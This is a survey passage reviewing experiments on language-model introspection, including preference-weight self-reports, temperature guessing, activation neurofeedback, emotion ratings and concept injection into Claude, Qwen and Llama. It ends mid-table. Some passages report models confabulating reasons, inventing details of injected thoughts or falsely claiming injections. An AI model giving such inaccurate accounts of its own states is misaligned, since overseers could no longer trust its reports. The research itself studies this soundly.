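Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to report preferences much more precise than a preference for risk. They had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini make decisions for 100 characters, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, where a positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute and a negative weight means it wants less. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

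A smaller example with three attributes and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for size, +80 for light and +20 for quiet. The researchers put each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, multiply it by its weight and add up the results:

- Flat A has size 0.9, light 0.4 and quiet 0.9, so it scores −54 + 32 + 18 = −4.
- Flat B has size 0.2, light 0.6 and quiet 0.3, so it scores −12 + 48 + 6 = 42.

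Macbeth therefore chooses flat B, although it is smaller and noisier. After training on many such choices, the model has to state the weights. The table compares a possible report with a guess based on what most people want from a flat.

| | Size | Light | Quiet | Correlation with the weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | −60 | +80 | +20 | |
| Model's report | −30 | +70 | +50 | 0.97 |
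| Common-sense guess | +80 | +60 | +40 | −0.57 |

A correlation of 1 means that the reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means no such relation. The model's report scores well because it gets the order of the weights right and the gaps between them roughly right, although none of its numbers is exact. The common-sense guess fails because Macbeth dislikes large flats. It would do well for a character who likes them, but the weights are random, so these successes and failures should cancel out over many characters. With only three weights, a high score could easily be luck, so the study calculates its correlations over all 500 weights.

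A model might not have fully learned the weights it was meant to learn. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each model make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights that best explained them. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then asked the models for their weights in separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

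The models' reports were therefore more than guesses from common knowledge, but a correlation of 0.54 means that they account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Accuracy improved when the researchers also trained the models to report their weights. They gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people in similar tests is about 0.80. Introspection adapters have a similar aim, but use one set of extra parameters for many models.

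The improvement carried over to 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences. When choosing a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model had to rely on its own assumptions about him. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights were no longer random, so common sense may guide both the choice and the report. Some of the gain could also come from learning how to use the scale. A model might at first give price a weight of +80 because price matters, then learn that a preference for low prices needs a minus sign.

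### A stored fact can be true without being an observation

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. Fine-tuning a model to choose small flats for Macbeth might also train it to report that Macbeth likes small flats. When asked, the model could then recall this fact without examining how it makes the choice. Using fictional characters makes this easier to imagine, since a statement about Macbeth's taste need not be self-knowledge.

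Two of the researchers develop this objection in a later post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025). Causal bypassing occurs when an experimenter's intervention changes both a model's state and its report of that state, but the report does not depend on the state. Fine-tuning is especially open to this problem because it can change many things at once. Morris and Plunkett note that Betley and colleagues had already recognized this possibility in their own work. This matters because a stored belief such as "I am risk-seeking" may be wrong in situations the training did not cover, whereas a report that depends on the actual tendency is more likely to stay accurate.

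Stored knowledge can explain the results of Betley and colleagues and the untrained reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study. It explains Binder and colleagues' test of changed behaviour poorly, because the model would have needed stored facts about its new answers to many prompts it had not seen in the training that changed its behaviour. Self-simulation explains that test much better, but it does not easily explain the reports of preference weights. A simulated choice between two flats yields only "A" or "B". To find five weights this way, a model would have to simulate many choices and work out what they had in common before writing its first number.

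*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some direct evidence that bypassing happens. It describes models trained only on the correct answers to report quantities from their own activations. Their reports matched the quantities well under normal conditions, but mostly did not change to match when the researchers altered the activations directly. However, these models were trained to report, so the result does not show that bypassing also explains accurate reports in models trained only on choices.

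### When accurate reports appear late in training

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models trained only on choices. Using adapters, they repeated the experiment with random preferences on five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Models of every size learned to choose correctly, but only the largest showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately.

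In the largest model, accurate reports appeared long after good choices. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was about 0.25. By step 3,000 these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report. The delay counts against the simplest version of the stored-knowledge objection, in which all training on what to choose also teaches the model what to report.

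Long training does not always have this effect. The researchers chose this model's training settings from 15 combinations, partly because those settings led to accurate reports. In a further test on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, some training runs produced accurate reports, while others led to equally good choices but inaccurate reports. The delay was also absent in Gemma. In each run, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed inaccurate.

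Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the accuracy of a model's reports depended on where in the network its preferences were located. They removed parts of the adapter layer by layer and found that the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the accurate model than in the inaccurate one. They then tested the idea on the 14-billion-weight Qwen3, which has 40 layers and could not report accurately when all of them were trained. It became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them. This is good evidence that location matters, because the researchers controlled where the model could store what it learned. They propose that preferences must enter the network early enough for the parts that put things into words to use them, but they have not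 shown this directly.

### Comparing a decision with a report by attribution patching

If an accurate report depends on the preference behind the choice, the two tasks should rely on some of the same parts of the network. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this overlap with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part contributes to an answer. It is faster in a large network than switching the parts on one at a time. The method calculates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each part and multiplies this by the amount the part adds. If a part adds 2 units to the activations and each unit changes the answer by 0.3, its score is 0.6. Because sensitivity can change as other parts become active, the researchers turned the adapter up from off to on in seven steps and averaged the results.

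The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. In each pair, one adapter was attached to the model from step 1,000 and the other to the model from step 3,000. Both versions made good choices, but only the later one reported the weights accurately. The researchers scored every part of each adapter twice, once for making a choice and once for reporting the weights, and measured how similar the two sets of scores were. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the scores were unrelated.

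The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but in the inaccurate group they relied on layer 49, which comes too late to affect anything at layer 38.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the overlap by intervention. They kept the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their full effect.

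The two groups of adapters were attached to different versions of the model, which weakens this evidence. Some of the greater overlap could come from the later version's longer training and be unrelated to accurate reporting. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version, where the accuracy of reports varied widely. Characters with more accurate reports showed more overlap, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the margin of error around it extended almost to zero.

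The findings also suggest that the stored-knowledge objection combines two possibilities. A model could store one record that guides its choices and another that supplies its reports, so that changing the first would not affect the second. Or it could use a single record for both, so that changing it would alter both the choice and the report. The overlap in the accurate adapters fits a single record better, and a single record would satisfy the grounding requirement. But the model could still be reporting a stored preference without monitoring its decision as it makes it.

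The method cannot yet show which of these is true of a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap considerably. Some accurate adapters had low similarity scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest they may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but do not come from the preferences they describe.

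## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model can describe itself correctly because it has access to its own states, or because anyone could guess the answer from the text. To tell these apart, researchers give an outsider, such as another model or a simple classifier, the same text and the same question, and compare the results:

self-advantage = accuracy of the self-report − accuracy of the best outsider at equal or lower cost

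A self-advantage above zero is evidence of privileged access. If it is zero or negative, the report may still have come from inside the model, but its accuracy is not evidence that it did. A positive result is always provisional, because researchers can only test the outsiders they think of, and a better one could remove the advantage. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for Llama over GPT-4o, but only after fine-tuning both models for the task. Studies of models without such training have mostly found no advantage.

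### Judging sentences

Linguists often ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answers as evidence of the grammar in their heads. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests whether this method works for language models. Models are a good test case because researchers can measure their preferences directly from the probability they give each sentence.

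In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "The keys to the cabinet are old" a log probability of −21 and "The keys to the cabinet is old" a log probability of −24, using natural logarithms. The difference of 3 means the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the correct sentence. The researchers then ask the model which sentence is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. If it gives "1" a probability of 90% and "2" a probability of 10%, its stated preference is the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Because a model may favour the answer "1" regardless of the sentences, the researchers ask again with the order reversed and average the two results. They use eight wordings of the question, some of which ask about one sentence at a time.

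If a model uses its own grammar when it answers, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than another model's probabilities. But some of this match would appear without any introspection, because a model resembles itself more than any other model. The researchers therefore compared 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model's answers match its near-twin's probabilities as well as its own, similarity is enough to explain the match.

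That is roughly what happened. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, their answers matched their own probabilities no better than the similarity between models predicted. Only pairs of unrelated models differed significantly from a model paired with itself. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, also found no evidence of privileged access.

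The models did well on grammar whether the researchers compared probabilities or asked questions, but the two methods often disagreed about particular sentences. Agreement between the methods was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked questions. Answering questions about grammar may draw on different knowledge from writing grammatical sentences.

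This raises a doubt about the grammar experiment. A model had to judge which sentence was better English, not which one it would be more likely to write. It could answer from rules learned from grammar books and have no reason to consult its own probabilities. The word-choice experiment is less open to this doubt because its question is closer to what the probabilities measure.

### Guessing the temperature

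A model gives every possible next token a score. The temperature, T, controls how the system turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

The table shows the effect on three invented candidates for the next word in "The elephant was".

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
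| tired | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| singing | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

The model nearly always writes the obvious word at a low temperature, and unusual words become much more common as the temperature rises. Temperature takes effect only after the model has scored the possible next words, so it affects later activations only through the words chosen.

Comșa and Shanahan consider temperature a useful test because people have no such setting, so a model cannot answer by copying what people say about themselves. It also cannot have learned the answer in training, because the user or developer can choose a different temperature for each conversation. They argue that an accurate report therefore needs a causal connection to the current setting.

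Comșa and Shanahan strengthened the connection between a model's temperature and its report by having Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants before judging its temperature. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered that its temperature was low, because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to its report. They use the examples to clarify the concept, not to measure accuracy, and note that the model sometimes answered incorrectly.

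Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, the statement is true and the fever helped cause it, but anyone else could have learned the same thing by reading the thermometer.

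They varied the elephant prompt to see what models relied on when reporting their temperature. Two GPT models and two newer Gemini models wrote a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or simply a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the video game *World of Warcraft*). The temperature ranged from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of them also reported high temperatures more often when writing about the fictional creatures. The models seem to have judged how creative the sentence was, which depended largely on the prompt.

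Song and colleagues then compared three ways of judging the temperature, using sentences written at settings of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above:

- In self-reflection, the model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response.
- In within-model prediction, the same model judges the finished sentence in a separate conversation, with a description of the original prompt.
- In across-model prediction, a different model does this.

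If writing the sentence gave a model extra information about its temperature, self-reflection should be more accurate than within-model prediction. A model might also recognize which words were improbable for it, which would make within-model prediction more accurate than across-model prediction. Song and colleagues found neither advantage, and neither self-reflection nor prediction was more accurate than a random baseline.

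The low accuracy makes the comparison less informative, because when every model is guessing, the self-advantage will be close to zero even if a model would do better with clearer evidence. Comșa and Shanahan chose an older Gemini model for their examples because its writing varied more with temperature, but Song and colleagues could no longer access it. The newer models' sentences may have contained too few clues for any model to judge the temperature. The result still weakens the original example, since even Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires a report to be accurate.

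### Labels made from a model's own activations

Temperature is a setting outside the network. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report their activations, which are inside it. The study adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it.

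Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts and recorded its activations. They then chose a direction in the space of activations and measured how far each sentence's activations pointed that way. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether its value was high or low. Then they showed the model a series of labelled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

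One direction came from a probe trained to distinguish moral from immoral acts. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least. Most of these have no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy improved as it saw more examples. It learned the morality labels fastest, and it learned labels from higher-ranked components more easily than labels from lower-ranked ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor their activations, but only along a small share of the possible directions.

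Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was learning the pattern from the sentences without examining its activations, which is possible when the labels separate kind acts from cruel ones. They tested this by shuffling the moral labels at random before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle still have predicted the new labels. But the labels were no longer related to what the sentences meant, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

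For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the average of the vectors that represent a sentence's tokens before the first layer processes them. These classifiers had information about which words a sentence contained, but not about their order or the activations that determined the label. With the same number of examples, they matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. Singh and colleagues found similar results with Llama 3.1 70B.

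The classifiers show that a model could succeed without privileged access, but not that Llama did. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret because a direction fitted to random labels may reflect only faint variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had found that models report such directions poorly. Models might be able to monitor only the most prominent directions, which may also be the easiest for outsiders to guess. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out a better version of the task.

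### Predicting which belief will dominate

A related experiment in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for the self-advantage formula. It studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model has learned. For example, a prompt might claim that George Auriol worked in London, when he actually worked in Paris, and then ask where he worked.

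The researchers recorded the model's hidden states as it answered. They inserted each state into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or London. They scored how dominant the London belief was by the share of states that led to a mention of London, so 60 out of 200 would give a score of 0.30. They sorted the scores into three groups, then gave models 30 examples and asked them to predict the group for new questions.

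Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to make the same predictions from the vectors for just two names. Some classifiers received the correct and false answers, here "Paris" and "London", and others received the question's subject and the false answer. None received the question or the misleading claim. The table compares each model's accuracy with that of the better classifier.

| Model | Belief | Self-report | Best outsider | Self-advantage |
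|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Correct answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Correct answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 |

The self-advantage is negative in every row. For Llama, though, the gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 are about as large as the standard deviations across repeated runs, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers detected how common each name was. Models tend to remember facts about common names better, which could affect how easily a misleading claim sways them.

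Whether this comparison was fair depends on which resources have to be equal. A simple classifier needs far less computation than a model with billions of weights, so it meets Song and colleagues' condition. But each classifier learned from 450 of the 900 examples, with the rest kept for testing, while the models saw only 30. That would not satisfy Li's requirement that both sides have the same resources. The table shows that the names alone are enough to predict the answers about as well as the models can, but not that an outsider would learn faster than a model from the same few examples.

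Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added a vector for the false answer to a model's activations, and the model then predicted a stronger false belief and a weaker correct one. They took this as preliminary evidence that the model was monitoring its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could have based its prediction on its representation of the two names. Changing that representation would change the prediction even if the model never monitored a belief. The intervention therefore shows that the activations influence the report, as any account of how the model works would predict, but it doesn't show what the report is about.

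### Keeping the text constant

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model must repeat the same sentence on each of 50 turns and try to increase a score shown after each turn. The score comes from a probe that measures sentiment, morality or truth in the model's activations, but the prompt does not explain this. Because the words stay the same, someone reading the conversation cannot work out which property the score rewards.

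The researchers used three scoring rules. When the probe measured sentiment, for example, one rewarded activations that looked positive, another rewarded ones that looked negative, and the third gave random scores. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions under the first two rules. But in the sentiment test at the middle layer, the activations became more positive under all three.

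Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four Llama and Qwen models, three sets of sentences and five depths in the network. Half used the probe, and half used the model's answers to a question about the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. They found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 45 comparisons, but every effect was small. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of these differences and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6, so there is little sign that control improves with size.

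Even the positive results may have a simpler cause. A mildly positive sentence gets high scores when the rule rewards positive activations and low scores when it rewards negative ones. A run of high scores might work like praise and make the activations more positive without the model controlling them. Of the 45 differences, 24 came from the sentiment sentences, which would fit this explanation.

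A model that fails this task may still have privileged access, as Aoki and colleagues acknowledge. The task requires the model to change its activations as well as detect them, and a model might be able to report a state it cannot control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found that when models could choose the sentences, outside models moved a model's scores as much as the model itself did, but that three of ten models showed small effects with a fixed sentence.

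### When the question changes the state

The self-advantage formula assumes that asking about a state does not change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found that asking models to rate how they feel can change the state they are rating.

The researchers held 100 conversations of ten turns each with eight open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. After each reply, the model answered separate questions rating its happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9. The researchers kept these questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation. They trained a probe for each state and compared the ratings with two probe readings, one from the model's reply before the question and one from the moment it began its answer.

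The earlier probe reading was a poor predictor of the ratings. Even in the cases where the two were clearly related, it accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the later reading. The question also shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, a large change. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted them just as much, so the shift didn't depend on asking about feelings.

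The ratings depended partly on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any other probe in only 9 of the 32. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, for example, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest much more closely than the probe for happiness. A report can therefore be causally affected by activations and still be a poor measure of the state it is about.

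The later reading may exaggerate how well the ratings reflect an internal state. It comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe could be detecting the number the model is about to give. The study also used only one wording for each rating question and compressed versions of the models. Larger models' ratings were no more closely related to the state before the question than smaller models' ratings were, but all of these models are small compared with the most capable ones.

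### Can a report based on public text be introspection?

Much of the disagreement about these experiments concerns what introspection is. Comșa and Shanahan can accept that an outsider might judge a model's temperature as well as the model can, because their definition doesn't require privileged access. They point out that some philosophers and psychologists think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Nisbett and Wilson's word-association study fits this view, since participants and observers made similar guesses about what had influenced the participants. If introspection requires privileged access, much of what people ordinarily call introspection might not qualify.

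Song and colleagues' objection is mainly practical. They want introspection to let people learn about a model without relying on an external evaluator. If a model only rereads its own text, another model could do the same job. A model would meet their definition if it could use little computation to report a state that an outsider could find only with a probe that takes much more. The report wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable.

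Defenders of the broader definition can answer that the text need not be public. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may not be able to see it. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could generate and assess sample text in this hidden reasoning, then report only its conclusion. Song and colleagues reply that a third party could prompt the model for similar text and assess that instead. This works for a stable setting such as temperature, but less well for explaining why the model gave one particular answer, since its reasoning might be different the next time. Even then, a developer who can read the hidden reasoning may have the same evidence as the model.

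Defenders can also argue that a report can be useful without being privileged. Comșa and Shanahan describe how a model might estimate its uncertainty by answering a question several times and measuring how similar the answers are. An outsider could run the same procedure with the same amount of computation, so Song and colleagues would not count it as introspection. But a user would still benefit from an accurate warning that the model was unsure. The procedure also shows why the warning is accurate, whereas Comșa and Shanahan worry that training a model to answer questions about itself could produce a "mysterious" ability whose causes nobody can identify.

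It can also be unclear whose self-knowledge a report expresses. A language model's record of a conversation is the text, and another model can continue that text as if it had written it. Comșa and Shanahan try to reduce this problem by asking for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. But a model still produces that response one token at a time, and another model could take over after any token. If all the evidence for a report is in the text, the model that wrote the text has no better claim to the report than another model. It would have a better claim if it also used activations left over from writing the text, which a different model would not have.

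Song and colleagues recognize that a model that could quickly read the value of a single neuron would meet the stricter definition, although few people would call this introspection. They suggest excluding such low-level states, but that requires a separate decision about which states matter.

The result can also depend on what the outsider is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues make this point about the random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o. An outsider cannot work out from a single conversation how much weight the model gives to size or light when it chooses a flat, but one who can ask for thousands of choices can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. The model's report then has an advantage only if the effort of collecting those choices counts against the outsider.

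## Detecting a concept planted in the model's activations

In most of the comparisons with outsiders, the evidence a model needed was in the text, so an outsider could find it too. Concept injection avoids this problem because the prompt gives no clue about whether a concept has been injected. Lindsey first published the experiment in October 2025, and several groups have since repeated it on open models. They mostly agree that some models can notice an injection, but they disagree about how to interpret this.

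### From a word to a vector

Lindsey chose 50 words at random, among them "bread", "oceans", "secrecy" and "xylophones". For each one, he gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which leaves roughly what distinguishes bread from other topics:

concept vector = activations for the word − average activations for other words

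During the test, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at the same layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Suppose that activations have only three dimensions, rather than the thousands in a real model, and that "bread" produces (4, 1, 3) while other words average (2, 1, 2) (these numbers are invented). Subtracting the average gives the concept vector (2, 0, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (4, 0, 2) to the activations at every token the injection covers.

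The test prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials contain an injection while others are controls. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model answers.

Another Claude model, Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, say that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The rule about order applies Lindsey's internality criterion, since a model that had already begun writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

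### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, this was an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed an injection in any of 100 control trials.

The failures depended partly on the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was too strong, the concept dominated its response, so that a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied the injection while showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", it answered "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Injections in later layers sometimes led the model to deny a thought, mention the concept by accident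 and then correct itself. The grading rules exclude such answers.

Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. One was that an injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". It did not say "yes" more often. The other was that the injection might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread could be one way to do that. He therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to bring up bread. It still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

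Success also depended on the model knowing about the experiment. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even successful trials support only the claim that the model detected and named the concept. Claude often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

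### Thoughts, accidents and aquariums

Three companion experiments used the same vectors to study other questions. In one, Lindsey gave the model a sentence to read and injected the vector for an unrelated word over the sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. A judge matched each answer to the second question to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models did both tasks correctly far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injection had evidently not replaced the text the model was reading. But a model asked for a word can name the injected one just because the injection makes that word more likely, so this result is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than the main experiment.

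In another experiment, Lindsey used a feature that lets users write the start of Claude's reply. He made the model respond to a sentence with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" over the sentence before the reply, the model more often claimed it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect.

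The model therefore seems to compare what it said with activations from before it said it. This may be the most interesting of the companion results, because nobody asked the model to look for an injection. It also recalls the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended a choice they had not made. However, the injection could have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" seem a sensible response. The model could still repeat the sentence correctly, but it might have done so even if the injection had changed how it understood the words. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, and injecting at the layer that worked best for detection had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

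In the last experiment, Lindsey asked models to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations shifted towards the vector for aquariums. The shift was smaller when he told them not to think about aquariums, but in most models it was still larger than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the aquarium signal had faded by the final layer, so it was unlikely to affect the words the model wrote. Every model showed the basic effect, but Lindsey notes that it may not require introspection, since a model can change its state without being able to report it.

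### Noticing that something happened, but not what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing and naming separately. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and expanded the list to 821 concepts.

At their best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. These percentages exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which were common at some settings. Neither model claimed an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a 10% false alarm rate would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30 trials.

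Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which Claude named the concept correctly, so it is comparable to the 13.9% and 12.9% figures, not to the detection rates. Claude did somewhat better than the open models by this measure, though the studies used different settings and graders.

The models' wrong guesses were the first sign that they did not know what the concept was. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model that half-recognized "trumpets" might be expected to guess a related word, such as "music". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts planted in it. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word, since it says "apple" with 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". That explanation works less well for Llama, which almost never answers "apple" to the same request.

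Lederman and Mahowald then looked for changes that would affect naming but not detection. They made three further comparisons:

- They had the model begin by saying the concept word, as in "Bread.", where it would normally acknowledge the instructions with "Ok." At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4. For Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points. Neither model raised a false alarm, even though the stray word was in plain view.
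- They stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before naming a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the model first detects that something is unusual, then has to name it and chooses a common word such as "apple". If the injection continues, it may push the model towards the correct word before the model settles on a common one. The model then gives the correct name because the injection affected its output, not because it read the name from its own state. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

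There is good evidence that detection and naming can vary separately, because several different changes affect them differently. It is harder to show that detection involves no information about the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald injected the concept into earlier layers, stopping the injection before the answer made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned it. In those cases, enough information must have survived from the prompt to produce the word. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) also found that models keep information about an earlier injection in the stored results of their computations. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could affect what the model says without being available to whatever detects the injection.

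Part of Qwen's 53.9% detection rate may reflect a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. Lindsey used unrelated questions to check for a general tendency to say "yes", and Lederman and Mahowald also found little such tendency with simple questions. They then asked questions that more closely resembled the injection prompt. At the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, and at the highest strength, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in itself more often than it made any of these false claims, so the effect does not disappear. Lindsey's check does not rule out the same tendency in Claude.

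### Injected concepts and suggested ones

Singh and colleagues asked what a model is detecting when it correctly reports an injection. In Lindsey's design, the injected trials are the only unusual ones, so a model that detects only that something is unusual will give the same answers as one that detects a change to its activations.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing and promoted a concept only through the prompt. The prompt began with many lines telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it said had to relate to sushi.

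They first gave models Lindsey's two options, injection or no injection. Google's Gemma 3 27B classified 48.5% of the gaslight trials as injections, but only 10.9% of the real injections. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, with few false alarms in ordinary control trials, but they also classified the suggestive prompts as injections.

That mistake is partly understandable if a prompt insists that the model think about sushi and the only explanation available is that a researcher planted the thought. In the three-way test, the researchers told the model that a third of the trials involved an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third neither, and asked it which had occurred. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers for one of the two wordings they tried.

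| What happened | Model answered "neither" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
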